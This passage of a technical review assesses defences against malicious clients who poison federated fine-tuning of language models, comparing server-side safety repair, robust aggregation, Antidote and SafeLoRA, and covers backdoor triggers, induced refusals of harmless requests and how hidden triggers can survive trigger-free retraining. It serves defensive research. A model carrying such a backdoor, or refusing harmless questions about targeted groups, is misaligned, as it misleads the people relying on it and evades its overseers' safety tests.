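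Level 1 was much weaker. It regained between 17% and 45% of the MD-Judge score lost to the attack, and reached only 17.50 with WildChat and BeaverTails. That is still more than any of the six robust aggregation rules achieved in the same settings.

Level 3, which uses no outside data or model, scored in between on MD-Judge, at 57.69 to 72.88. The most damaged model rose from 5.78 before the repair to 62.12 after it, ending higher than the model that started at 12.31 and reached 57.69. A model's usual answers to harmful questions may therefore be a poor guide to how well it can write safe ones when reminded.

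Even for the Level 2 models, MD-Judge labelled about one answer in six as unsafe with LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails, and more than one in four with WildChat and generated data.

### Why the safety scores disagree

With LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails, the Level 2 model scored 18 points higher than the unattacked model on MD-Judge but almost 6 points lower on Rule. Differences in wording probably explain this. The chatbot refusals in the honest clients' data tend to use stock phrases, whereas the Mistral model may explain why a request is illegal, as in the phone-hacking example. Such an answer can be safe without containing any phrase on Rule's list.

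MD-Judge accepted 84.23% of the Level 2 model's answers and Rule accepted 77.31%, so at least 6.92% of the answers passed MD-Judge without containing a listed phrase. For the unattacked model, at least 16.73% of answers contained a listed phrase but failed MD-Judge.

By the same calculation, Level 1 looks worse than its Rule scores suggest. With WildChat and BeaverTails, at least 39.81% of the Level 1 model's answers contained a refusal phrase and still counted as unsafe on MD-Judge. In that setting, Level 1 recovered 46% of the loss the attack caused on Rule, but only 17% of the loss on MD-Judge. The model seems to have learned to use refusal phrases better than it learned to avoid unsafe answers.

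The reward model's scores mostly agree with MD-Judge's. With LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails, the score was −1.72 without an attack, −2.97 after the attack and −0.99 after the Level 2 repair. Level 2 scored better than the unattacked model in all four settings, while Level 3 did so only with LMSYS-Chat.

MD-Judge is probably the better measure here, but both it and the reward model are trained networks that might favour the polite explanations another language model writes. The choice of measure could also change which defence looks best elsewhere. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) reports experiments with Llama-2-7B and poisoned fine-tuning data that showed a trade-off between defences rather than a single best one.

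### Safer than a model that nobody attacked

Ye and colleagues describe the repaired model as matching or even surpassing the safety of a model trained without malicious clients. On MD-Judge this is true at Levels 2 and 3. But the unattacked models had learned refusals from the clients' chat logs alone, and they scored only 66.15 with LMSYS-Chat and 43.27 with WildChat. Level 2 data trains the model to answer safely far more directly, so it can make the model safer than training on the honest clients' data would, whether or not there is an attack.

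An experiment without attackers supports this explanation. Ye and colleagues trained ten honest WildChat clients and then applied the repair. The table compares the resulting MD-Judge scores with those from the attacked WildChat federations.

| Repair | No attack | BeaverTails attack | Generated-data attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.27 | 12.31 | 5.78 |
| Level 1 | 41.35 | 17.50 | 13.27 |
| Level 2 | 74.62 | 82.12 | 72.50 |
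| Level 3 | 69.62 | 57.69 | 62.12 |

Level 2 added 31 points to an unattacked model. A gain of 69.81 points after an attack therefore includes both repair of the damage and safety training the model never had.

Comparing repaired models with each other better shows whether the attack left lasting damage. At Level 2, it apparently left none. After repair, one attacked model scored slightly below the unattacked one and the other scored 7.5 points above it. The attack is unlikely to have helped, so the 7.5-point difference is probably due to chance, which suggests that repaired scores can vary by several points from run to run.

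At Level 3, the attacked models ended 12 and 7.5 points below the unattacked one. The difference is much larger on Rule, where the unattacked model scored 88.08 after the repair and the attacked ones scored 51.54 and 58.08. These gaps would be expected if a damaged model writes poorer safety data for itself. Level 1 left most of the damage unrepaired. It also failed to improve the unattacked model, which apparently learned no more about safety from the Level 1 dataset than from the WildChat clients' own data. Ye and colleagues ran this comparison only with WildChat.

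Some newer base models leave less room for such gains. In Tao and colleagues' simulations, Qwen2.5-7B scored at least 95 on MD-Judge without an attack. If the repair brought an attacked Qwen model to 84, about the best result in the four main settings, the model would still be at least 11 points below its unattacked score. It is not known whether the repair would bring a stronger model above 84.

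### More clients, more attackers and another base model

Ye and colleagues repeated the Level 2 repair under other conditions. Each cell again shows the Rule, MD-Judge and MT-1 scores, with a dash for any score they do not report. The rows that vary the share of malicious clients use WildChat and BeaverTails data.

| Experiment | No attack | Attack, no repair | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 clients | 77.12 / 55.96 / 4.20 | 40.58 / 11.35 / 3.86 | 81.73 / 80.77 / 4.34 |
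| 100 clients | 79.23 / 54.62 / 4.23 | 37.31 / 9.42 / 3.93 | 79.23 / 82.12 / 4.24 |
| Half programming data | 60.00 / 42.12 / 4.08 | 35.19 / 7.50 / 3.86 | 76.73 / 87.88 / 4.11 |
| Mistral-7B as base model | 89.81 / – / 5.26 | 45.77 / – / 5.15 | 89.04 / – / 5.04 |
| 10% malicious clients | 79.04 / – / – | 54.81 / – / – | 75.77 / – / – |
| 20% malicious clients | 79.04 / – / – | 36.15 / – / – | 74.23 / – / – |
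| 40% malicious clients | 79.04 / – / – | 34.04 / – / – | 77.69 / – / – |

When the number of clients varied but the malicious share stayed at 30%, safety recovered to about the same level as with ten clients. This is unsurprising because the server repairs a single merged model, and its work does not grow with the number of clients.

The share of malicious clients also had no clear effect on the result. With 30%, the repaired model's Rule score was 82.12, higher than with 10%, 20% or 40%. All four scores are within about 5 points of the unattacked model's 79.04. Most of the damage comes from the first few attackers, so a repair that can handle two malicious clients in ten may not need to be much stronger to handle four. But Ye and colleagues report only the Rule score for this test and did not test shares above 40%.

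In the experiment with programming data, the honest clients supplied fewer refusals, but the Level 2 model still scored 87.88 on MD-Judge, higher than in any of the four main settings. The safety of a Level 2 model therefore seems to depend more on the defence data than on how safe the federation would have been without attackers. Level 1 raised the score only from 7.50 to 25.77. Ye and colleagues report no Level 3 result for this experiment.

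With Mistral-7B as the base model, the repair returned the Rule score almost exactly to its level before the attack. This is evidence that the method does not depend on peculiarities of Llama 2, but it comes from a single setting, with LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails. The case was also favourable, because the outside model that wrote the defence data belonged to the Mistral family too, so its answers may have been unusually easy for the merged model to imitate.

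### Adding the repair to robust aggregation

Ye and colleagues also applied Level 2 to models merged by FedAvg and by each of the six robust aggregation rules, again with LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails. The repair raised the seven models' MD-Judge scores from 23.65–27.88 to 82.31–88.08. The average gain was 59.75 points, slightly more than the 57.25 stated in the paper's text.

The robust aggregation rules contributed very little. After the repair, the six models that used them averaged 85.35 on MD-Judge and 79.36 on Rule, compared with 84.23 and 77.31 for FedAvg. Krum had the highest MD-Judge score before the repair and the lowest after it, while FoolsGold, which had been slightly worse than FedAvg, ended highest. These results give little reason to run a robust aggregation rule alongside the repair to make the final model safer. Such a rule might still help protect people who use the model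 before training ends, but this is doubtful too, because the gains without the repair were small.

### Effects on helpfulness

Ye and colleagues say that the repair improves safety without a significant loss of helpfulness. The evidence on helpfulness is good for Level 2 with LMSYS-Chat clients, where the average MT-1 score across the seven merging rules was 4.05 before the repair and 4.04 after it. Some individual scores rose and others fell.

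With WildChat clients, Level 2 lowered MT-1 from 4.54 to 4.33 in the BeaverTails setting, from 4.40 to 4.13 with generated attack data, and from 4.75 to 4.24 without an attack. Ye and colleagues write that their defence does not sacrifice helpfulness in the run without attackers. They cite Level 3, where MT-1 fell by only 0.10, but the drop of 0.51 at Level 2 does not fit their claim.

Level 3 reduced helpfulness in all four main settings. The largest fall was from 4.14 to 3.73, with LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails, and the smallest was from 4.40 to 4.33. Level 1 left MT-1 roughly unchanged with LMSYS-Chat and raised it by 0.31 and 0.21 with WildChat. The Level 1 data seems to have been better at keeping the model helpful than at making it safe.

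Many of these differences are no larger than the variation between runs. The trimmed mean again helps estimate that variation, because with three updates it should match either the plain average or the median. In the WildChat runs without an attack, it scored 4.36 on MT-1, while the plain average scored 4.75 and the median 4.70, so chance alone must have moved the score by at least 0.34. The paper also reports two MT-1 scores, 4.23 and 4.14, for what appears to be the same Level 2 model. A single fall of 0.41 is weak evidence, but Level 3 lowered the score in all five settings, including the one without attackers. If rises and falls were equally likely, that would happen only about once in 32 times.

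Training length may explain part of the Level 3 loss. Of the five step counts Ye and colleagues tried, 400 gave the highest MT-1 in all four settings. If the step count made no difference, the chance of the same one being best in all four would be 1 in 125. A server could therefore stop a little earlier than the main experiments, but stopping much earlier might leave the model less safe. With WildChat and BeaverTails, the lowest MD-Judge score at any of the five step counts was 41.73, about 16 points below the result at 500 steps but 29 points above the unrepaired model.

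The quality of the generated data may explain why Level 2 affected WildChat models more. In the four main settings and the run without an attack, Level 2 models all scored between 4.13 and 4.33 on MT-1, although their scores before the repair ranged from 4.14 to 4.75. The repair may move a model towards the level of helpfulness that the generated data can support, so a model that started out more helpful would lose more.

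Ye and colleagues also fine-tuned the pre-trained Llama 2 on the Level 2 data alone, without federated training. This made the model safer but less helpful than ordinary training on local data did. Fine-tuning the attacked global model on the same data improved safety with no loss of helpfulness. The server therefore cannot replace federated training with its own small dataset. The model learns to be useful from the clients' data, and the defence data mainly corrects how it handles harmful requests.

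Only 10 of the 80 MT-1 questions concern coding, so a stable score is weak evidence that a model has kept a specialised skill like this. Ye and colleagues ran a separate test for that.

### What the experiments could not show

The three safety benchmarks that Ye and colleagues refer to (Rule, MD-Judge and the reward model) are three ways of scoring answers to the same AdvBench requests. Those requests are mostly blunt, as are the harmful questions that the Level 2 and Level 3 procedures generate. The results therefore show that the repaired model handles plain requests like those it was trained on, but not how it responds when a user disguises a request or presents it as fiction.

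Each test, including those of safety, also consists of one prompt and one answer. Ye and colleagues evaluated only the first turn of MT-Bench because they studied single-turn training. A user who gets a refusal can rephrase the question or ask for the information in pieces, so federations that build chatbots would need to know whether the repaired model keeps refusing over several turns.

None of the experiments measures how often the repaired model refuses harmless requests, including ones that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a weed or a stuck computer process. Neither AdvBench nor MT-1 would reveal these refusals, so some of the improvement could come from the model refusing too much. The normal data in the defence dataset should limit this, but its everyday questions about currency or fitness are not the borderline cases where a model is most likely to make mistakes.

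Work on other fine-tuned models suggests that this gap matters. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), which proposes a patch for fine-tuned models, scores excessive refusal separately from safety. Before any patch, fine-tuned Qwen models scored on average 20.1 points worse on this measure than the models they came from, while fine-tuned Llama models scored about 2.6 points better. Further training can therefore have a large effect on excessive refusal, and the effect can differ between model families. Adding a test would not be difficult, because public test sets for excessive refusal, such as XSTest, already exist.

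The attackers in these experiments trained on harmful answers until federated training ended, but none anticipated the repair by making the damage harder to correct or hiding it from the server's safety tests. The researchers also knew exactly what the attack was. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* points out that a provider who detects a loss of safety may not know how fine-tuning altered the model or which examples were responsible. Server-side fine-tuning does not require that knowledge, but its success against one known kind of harmful data does not guarantee success against others.

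Both base models, Llama 2 and Mistral-7B, have about seven billion parameters and date from 2023. The tables give one score per condition, with no repeated runs or error ranges. This hardly matters for a Level 2 gain of 70 points, but it matters for most of the MT-1 comparisons and the smaller Level 1 gains.

### Later tests on newer models

No one appears to have published an exact repeat of the repair on a newer model. Tao and colleagues rebuilt the attack on two newer models but left out server-side fine-tuning, and *FedDetox* moves the safety work to the clients' devices.

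In a paper from October 2026, Ma and colleagues also compare only methods that act during merging. After their federation had trained on four safety topics in turn, the average MD-Judge score was 52.62 with plain averaging, 95.34 with the Shadow-Level probe and 95.98 with their own method. These results show that the repair now has much stronger competitors than the six rules Ye and colleagues tested it against, at least when a server can see each client's update and has labelled examples of malicious ones. They do not show that either method is better than the repair, because Ma and colleagues used their own test questions.

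The closest thing to an independent test is Noh and Baek's experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in which the server repaired the model after every round and recovered most of the lost safety. The results were almost the same when they replaced FedAvg with SCAFFOLD, a training method that corrects for differences between clients' data. With SCAFFOLD, the repair raised the Rule score on AdvBench from 72.7 to 96.5 and the MT-Bench score from 2.9 to 5.9.

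This result, from a different research team using a newer model, supports the general idea that a server can restore safety by training the merged model on safe answers. It is a weaker test of the procedure Ye and colleagues propose, because the harmful data was spread evenly over all the clients instead of coming from a malicious minority, and the server trained for 2,500 steps in total, five times as many as Ye and colleagues used. Noh and Baek also did not use MD-Judge, so their AdvBench results use only Rule.

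## What the repair costs on the task the clients trained for

Clients join a federation to get a model that does their task better, so they would gain little from a repair that made the model safe but worse at that task. Two experiments measured this loss in performance. Li and colleagues found a small loss on the clients' medical questions and a large one in mathematics, while Ye and colleagues found no loss in programming. The clients in the first experiment were not training the model in mathematics, so the results conflict less than they seem to.

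### Safety training after a medical federation

Li and colleagues ended their 14-round medical experiment on three chat models with a repair of this kind. Malicious clients had raised the attack success rate to as much as 57% on AdvBench and 65% on JailbreakBench, and it stayed high after they left. In the last four rounds, only three new clients took part, and their training on safety conversations brought the rate below 10%.

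During those last rounds, LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct lost up to 3% in accuracy on medical questions and 20% on mathematics problems. Li and colleagues call such losses an "alignment tax" and write in their introduction that the safety training "dramatically compromises" accuracy on the target task. A 3% loss hardly supports that wording, but they give figures for only one of the three models and show the results for the other two in graphs.

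How much a 3% loss matters depends on how much the clients had gained. In a separate experiment by the same group, medical training raised the accuracy of Phi-3.5-Mini from 56.9% to 64.5%. A loss of 3 points would cancel about two-fifths of that gain. Li and colleagues suspect that newer models saw these public exam questions during pre-training. If so, the risk may be greater in a real federation than in this test, because the model would learn more of its skill from private data and might lose that skill more easily.

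### What damaged the mathematics

Li and colleagues' experiments with robust aggregation rules suggest that something other than the clients' training on medicine caused the loss in mathematics, although the team had expected that training to cause some loss. In the runs below, 12 honest clients trained Phi-3.5-Mini on medical questions alongside three malicious clients.

| Merging rule | Attack success on AdvBench | Mathematics accuracy |
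|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.3% | 80.0% |
| Plain average | 83.5% | 71.1% |
| Median | 84.5% | 73.6% |
| GeoMed | 83.5% | 75.0% |
| DnC | 1.0% | 79.4% |
| ClippedClustering | 0.0% | 79.5% |

The two rules that stopped the attack also preserved the model's accuracy in mathematics, so the harmful data probably caused most of the drop and the medical questions very little. The reverse experiment, in which the honest clients trained on mathematics, fits this explanation. Medical accuracy fell from 56.9% to 26.2% with plain averaging, but only to 53.0% with ClippedClustering, which again stopped the attack.

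Safety conversations teach the opposite of what harmful answers teach, but both are chat with no worked calculations. Training on either may teach a model to answer a mathematics problem conversationally instead of working through the steps. Li and colleagues extract the final answer from each response automatically, so a change of format could also lower the score of a model that still knows the method. They did not examine the wrong answers, and doing so would show how much of the 20% was lost ability.

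### A programming test with 164 problems

Ye and colleagues tested the model's programming ability in the federation where programming exercises made up half of each honest client's data. They used HumanEval, which measures how many of 164 short programming problems a model solves on its first attempt. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | HumanEval | Problems solved |
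|---|---|---|
| No attack | 17.07% | 28 |
| Attack, no repair | 14.63% | 24 |
| Attack, Krum | 17.68% | 29 |
| Attack, DnC | 18.29% | 30 |
| Attack, Level 1 repair | 15.24% | 25 |
| Attack, Level 2 repair | 17.68% | 29 |

The model repaired at Level 2, where an outside model writes the defence data, solved five more problems than the attacked model and one more than the unattacked one. Ye and colleagues conclude that Levels 1 and 2 both improve coding ability, though the improvement at Level 1 is a single problem.

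Differences this small could easily be chance. If the 164 problems are a random sample of possible ones, the standard error of a score near 17% is

√(0.17 × 0.83 / 164) ≈ 0.029

or about 3 percentage points. The whole table spans less than 4 points. Krum also matched the Level 2 score without any repair, while leaving the model unsafe, so the gain after the repair is poor evidence that the repair caused it.

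The test makes a severe loss unlikely, because halving the number of solved problems from 28 to 14 would have lowered the score to 8.5%, which would be hard to miss. But a loss as small as the 3% that Li and colleagues found in medicine could have gone unnoticed. Ye and colleagues do not report how well Llama 2 did on HumanEval before federated training, so their results do not show how much programming skill the clients had taught it.

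### Why the results differ

One study found a loss of up to 3% on the task the clients were training for, and the other found a gain of 3 points that may be due to chance. These results are compatible. The programming experiment had no result comparable to the 20% loss in mathematics. Its only other test of ability was MT-Bench, on which Level 2 scored slightly above the attacked model.

The training data is the most obvious reason the repair might have reduced task performance more in the medical experiment. Li and colleagues mention no ordinary instructions alongside their safety conversations, whereas Ye and colleagues included normal data. Zhang and colleagues found that safety and task examples often pull a model's weights in conflicting directions, so the normal data may have partly offset the pull of the safety examples during the repair. But it covered everyday topics, so if it protected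 the model's coding ability, it probably did so by preserving the model's general tendency to give full, direct answers.

The high learning rate in the medical experiment may matter just as much, because larger steps change a model more, including in ways unrelated to safety. A direct comparison is impossible without the learning rate Ye and colleagues used for their repair.

The models also differed in how much accuracy they could lose. Li and colleagues started from chat models that the developers had already trained extensively, and Phi-3.5-Mini solved 80% of the mathematics problems before federated fine-tuning. Ye and colleagues started from a base model that solved about one in six programming problems even after training without an attack.

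Whether the clients or the server ran the safety training probably matters least. If three clients train on similar data and the server averages their updates, the resulting model should be much the same as if one server had trained on that data.

Neither group tested any of these explanations. To test them, someone could repeat the last four medical rounds with ordinary instructions mixed in, and again with a lower learning rate. A third run could include medical questions, to find out whether a server with suitable task data could avoid the drop in medical performance. Until then, the ordinary instructions are a plausible but unproven reason for the smaller drop in programming performance.

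### Borrowing from ordinary fine-tuning

Companies that fine-tune models on customers' data face a similar problem, because a customer can upload harmful examples. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a survey by Li and colleagues, groups defences by whether they act before, during or after fine-tuning. A federated server controls the model before the first round and after the last one, but depends on the clients in between.

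That rules out relying on defences that act during training. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a strong one, SafeHold, which adds eight fixed safety examples to the provider's training procedure. It keeps the model's first word close to what the original model would have produced and trains the model on complete refusals. Compared with undefended fine-tuning, it lowered attack success by 72.03 percentage points on average and raised HumanEval by 10.24 points. The provider can enforce SafeHold because it runs the training.

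The server could use some of these techniques in the repair, which it runs itself. SafeGrad, for example, compares the task and safety gradients (the directions in which each kind of example would move the weights) at every step and removes the conflict between them. A server could do the same with the gradients from its normal and aligned data, so that learning to refuse interferes less with being helpful. This would protect only skills that the normal data covers, and it appears to be untested in a federation.

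Defences that act before fine-tuning are easier to adopt, because the server chooses the model it sends out. Vaccine trains a model to stay safe when small disturbances shift its internal activations. Booster simulates a harmful training step and adjusts the weights so that such a step has less effect. The server can use either method without knowing what data the clients hold.

The evidence for Vaccine and Booster is weak. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, which combines the two, the best refusal rate after an attack was 50% (five refusals to ten prompts in a single run), and it came from Booster alone. Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024) found in *Antidote* that Vaccine and three other defences failed when fine-tuning used a high learning rate or many passes through the data. A malicious client could choose both settings.

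Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, ran a tougher comparison in which half of the fine-tuning examples were harmful. After training on a sentiment task, a classifier flagged 54.6% of Qwen-3.5-4B's answers to harmful prompts with no defence, 68.8% with Vaccine and 66.5% with Booster. Both defences did somewhat better than no defence on the same task with two larger models, but a server could not rely on them.

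### Removing the weights behind harmful answers

Antidote acts after fine-tuning and needs no information about how the training went, so it suits a server that cannot observe its clients. It looks for the weights that contribute most to harmful answers and sets them to zero.

To find them, the server runs a set of harmful questions and answers through the model and gives each weight a score:

hⱼ = average of |wⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖

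Here wⱼ is the weight, ‖Xⱼ‖ is the strength of the signal that reaches it, and the average is over the harmful examples. A weight of 0.5 that receives a signal of strength 2 scores 1.0, while a weight of −1.5 that receives a signal of strength 0.4 scores only 0.6. By default, Antidote zeroes the 20% of weights with the highest scores.

The score measures only how much a weight matters for harmful answers. Zeroing a weight that also matters for useful answers would hurt the model's performance on the task. This may be why Huang and colleagues zeroed only 5% of weights in their experiments with school mathematics.

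Llama 2 7B was fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of sentences, with varying shares of harmful data in the training set. The harmful score is the percentage of the model's answers to harmful prompts that a classifier flags as unsafe, so a lower score is better.

| Share of harmful data | Harmful score, no defence | Harmful score, Antidote | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, Antidote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
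| None | 52.30 | 52.90 | 95.87% | 93.58% |
| 5% | 76.70 | 61.20 | 95.18% | 93.46% |
| 20% | 79.40 | 64.60 | 95.18% | 93.35% |
| 50% | 80.20 | 64.50 | 93.69% | 91.74% |

Antidote reduced harm by about 15 points and accuracy by about 2, and it remained effective as the share of harmful data grew. But the classifier still flagged more than 60% of the answers from every poisoned model. Without harmful data, Antidote reduced accuracy by 2.29 points and did not improve safety, which matters to a server operator who does not know whether anyone attacked. These figures come from the 2024 preprint. Huang and colleagues published the method at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025.

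Later methods are designed to be more selective. *Safe Delta* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much each part of the fine-tuning change reduces safety. It keeps the parts that help the task most within a limit on total safety loss, then adds a correction for the loss that remains. This reportedly preserved safety on four varied datasets without reducing the gains from benign data. *Panacea* (Wang et al., 2025) instead adds a small perturbation to all the weights. Purely random perturbations made a fine-tuned model safer but worse at its task, so *Panacea* adapts the perturbation to limit that damage. The reported average harmful scores were up to 21.2% lower, with task performance maintained.

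### Keeping only the safe part of an update

SafeLoRA compares the weights of a developer's base model with those of its safety-trained version and treats the difference as the direction of safety. It then projects an adapter's update onto that direction wherever the update deviates too far from it (*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, 2026). The method requires no data and no further training.

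SafeLoRA can remove what the model learned for the task along with harmful changes. Suppose the safety direction is (1, 0) and the update is (3, 4). The projection is (3, 0), and its cosine similarity to the original update is 3/5 = 0.6. If the threshold is 0.7, SafeLoRA replaces the update with (3, 0) because the similarity is below it. This removes the 4, whether it came from an attacker's harmful answers or an honest client's mathematics data.

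Entesari and Fazlyab measured how the repair affected task accuracy in the same comparison, again with half of the training examples harmful. Each cell gives the harmful score and then the task accuracy, both in per cent.

| Model and task | Before task training | After task training | After SafeLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B, sentiment | 35.0 / 94.0 | 54.6 / 97.3 | 36.3 / 95.2 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B, mathematics | 35.0 / 17.0 | 63.7 / 63.3 | 35.8 / 13.5 |
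| Llama-3.1-8B, sentiment | 78.6 / 83.0 | 91.0 / 99.5 | 79.4 / 87.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 78.6 / 17.5 | 89.4 / 35.5 | 77.8 / 17.3 |

SafeLoRA returned the harmful score almost exactly to its starting point in all four cases. It did the same to accuracy in mathematics, so the models lost what they had learned from training. On sentiment, SafeLoRA kept only about a third of Qwen's gain. Qwen's accuracy was 95.2% after the repair, but it had already been 94.0% before training on the task.

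The same caution applies to the medical experiment by Li and colleagues. A small fall in accuracy after a repair can mean that the repair preserved most of what the model learned from the clients, or that the model had learned little from them to begin with. A federation should therefore compare the model's accuracy before training, after training and after the repair.

SafeLoRA also cannot make a model safer than the one it started from. The Llama model in this comparison had a harmful score of 78.6 before the poisoned training, so returning to that level still left the score high. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* has a similar limit, because it combines the weights from before and after fine-tuning. With a LoRA adapter, an equal combination halves the correction BA, which reduces the honest clients' contribution as much as the attackers'.

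### From one dataset to a merged model

All these results come from models that a single party fine-tuned. Nobody appears to have tested Antidote, Safe Delta or SafeLoRA on a model merged from many clients. A server could apply any of them to the merged adapter without seeing individual updates, so they should be compatible with secure aggregation. Training on a dataset that is 20% or 50% harmful also resembles a federation in which 30% of clients are malicious. But averaging the A and B matrices separately distorts the merged update, and clients with different tasks pull it in different directions. Either effect could make harmful changes harder to separate from useful ones.

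The starting model would also limit the choice of repair. SafeLoRA and weight merging suit federations that begin with a safe chat model, like those of Li and colleagues. Ye and colleagues began with a base model that had no safety training to restore. Their server could have used the chat version of Llama 2 as a reference for SafeLoRA, but not every developer releases both base and chat versions. Server-side fine-tuning needs no safe reference model because it teaches refusals directly.

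To choose between these methods, the server would have to measure how much each one lowers accuracy on the clients' task, for which it usually has no data. It could send the repaired model to the clients and ask each for its accuracy before and after the repair. Malicious clients might lie, but the median reported change would still fall within the range of honest answers as long as most clients were honest.

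## Hidden triggers and induced refusals

The server can judge its repair by how the model answers harmful prompts, but that test can miss two kinds of poisoning. A backdoor makes the model misbehave only when a trigger, such as a particular phrase, appears in the prompt. Induced refusal makes the model refuse to answer harmless questions about a chosen group or topic. Neither has to change how the model answers plainly harmful requests, so high safety scores after the repair are poor evidence that the model is free of them.

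### How little poisoned data a backdoor needs

In *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) simulated ten clients fine-tuning Llama-2-7B or Vicuna-7B (a chat model derived from Llama) on factual questions. One training example in ten paired a trigger with the attacker's chosen output, and every client held some of these examples. Attack success was over 85% according to the abstract, and above 92% in the main results for all eight combinations of model, dataset and trigger. With only 2% of the data poisoned, it was above 70%. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell only slightly as the poisoned share rose, so measuring accuracy on the clients' task would probably not reveal the backdoor.

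The clients in this simulation had unknowingly collected poisoned examples from outside sources, such as public chat logs, so none of them was malicious. Attack success stayed below 1% when only one client in ten held such examples, but exceeded 60% when four in ten did. Krum and FreqFed, a rule based on detecting unusual frequency patterns in updates, kept attack success near zero as long as fewer than half the clients were affected. The abstract's description of existing defences as "fundamentally ineffective" therefore fits only the case where most clients hold poisoned data.

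### Which backdoors an ordinary test reveals

*FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied deliberate attacks by up to four malicious clients out of ten. It tested five known types of backdoor for each aim. The table gives the range of attack success rates for Llama 2 7B Chat with plain averaging.

| Aim of the backdoor | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Comply with harmful requests | 40–47% | 43–57% |
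| Give negative answers | 0–3% | 44–92% |
| Refuse ordinary requests | 0–1% | 40–91% |

The trigger made little difference when the backdoor was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model becomes more willing to comply in general. Testing such a model on AdvBench would reveal the damage, and the server's repair would have harmful compliance to correct. The other two backdoors were almost invisible without the trigger.

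Backdoors for harmful requests can be better hidden than this. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) describes a model, fine-tuned by a single party, that gave harmful answers when the prompt began with a fixed string. Without the string, it did so only 6.33% of the time, about as often as its base model.

The defence in *FedGraph* treats unusually close agreement between updates as a sign of attack, as FoolsGold does. In tests with negative-answer backdoors, it caught 95.5% of malicious updates and wrongly removed 2.33% of honest ones. It needs access to each client's update, which ordinary secure aggregation prevents. With plain averaging, the reported perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was about 256,000, while guessing at random among Llama 2's 32,000 tokens would score 32,000. Something was badly wrong with either the models or the measurements,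 so the attack rates may be unreliable.

### Finding poisoned examples on the clients

If honest clients hold the poisoned data, they can help find it. *ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that runs once, before the first round of training.

1. Each client calculates the gradient of each training example for one small adapter matrix in the model's last layer. It then separates the gradient into slowly and rapidly varying patterns. A backdoor ties many different questions to one output, and models tend to learn such a link quickly, through the slowly varying patterns.
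2. The client sorts its examples into clusters by these patterns and sends the server the average of the largest cluster. If the clusters are not clearly separate, the client treats all its data as clean.
3. The server clusters the averages from all clients, takes the centre of the largest group and sends it back.
4. Each client adds this centre to its own data as an extra point and clusters again. It keeps the examples that fall in the same cluster as the centre and discards the rest.

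The server's correction matters most when poisoned examples outnumber clean ones on a client, because that client's largest cluster is then the poisoned one. In one test, 60% of clients had mostly poisoned data, from two different attackers. Clients found 11% of the poisoned examples on their own and 99% with the server's correction.

In the main experiments, Zhao and colleagues tested the method against four types of backdoor on four question-answering datasets, with 25 clients that each had 10% poisoned data. The method found 92–100% of the poisoned examples and reduced attack success to zero in all 16 cases. It added about 13 seconds to the whole training run. It also discarded some clean data. Judging by the published scores, about a quarter of the flagged examples were clean in the worst of the 16 cases, and nearly half were clean in a test with a one-billion-parameter model. When none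 of the data was poisoned, the method lowered accuracy by less than one point.

All four backdoors made the model add the same misleading sentence, which suits a method designed to find many questions tied to one output. The experiments did not include a backdoor for harmful requests, which has a different answer for each request. When the researchers tied a trigger to four different outputs, detection fell to 62%, although that backdoor barely worked even without a defence.

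*ProtegoFed* also depends on the clients' cooperation. Honest clients still found over 99% of their poisoned examples when 40% of clients were malicious, but malicious clients keep their own poisoned examples. *ProtegoFed* therefore recommends adding a rule such as FreqFed, which again requires the server to see individual updates.

### Why training without the trigger may not remove it

The server's repair needs no cooperation from clients, but its defence dataset is unlikely to contain a trigger that the server does not know. A simplified model shows the difficulty. Let the probability that the model misbehaves be

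p = σ(a + b·t)

Here σ is the function that Tao and colleagues' probe uses to turn a score into a probability, t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, a is the model's general tendency to misbehave, and b is how much the trigger adds to that tendency. With a = −2 and b = 5, the model misbehaves 12% of the time without the trigger and 95% of the time with it.

In training data without the trigger, t is always 0, so b has no effect on the loss and training changes only a. Suppose the repair lowers a to −4. Misbehaviour without the trigger falls to 2%, but with the trigger it is still 73%. Lowering the rate with the trigger to 12% would require a = −7. The server has little reason to train that long, because its tests already show little misbehaviour, and each further step changes a less as the loss approaches its minimum.

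In a real network, the same weights affect prompts with and without the trigger, so ordinary training may also weaken b, though experiments are needed to measure by how much. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) proposes a way to edit backdoors out of a model's weights and compares it with two forms of fine-tuning. One trains on ordinary instructions, and the other trains on the same instructions with the trigger inserted. The second would change b directly, but a server can use it only if it knows the trigger.

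### Tests of later fine-tuning

Nobody appears to have tested server-side safety fine-tuning against a backdoor planted by federated clients. The nearest federated experiment is by Zhu and colleagues, in which a dishonest server made a model advertise a clinic in response to certain questions. Clients who received the model then fine-tuned it on ordinary, benign question-answer pairs, five per step, and this gradually suppressed the backdoor. The result is encouraging for server-side fine-tuning, but the clients did not train on general safety data. If some of their questions resembled those that triggered the advertisement, they also had an advantage over a server operator who knows nothing about the trigger.

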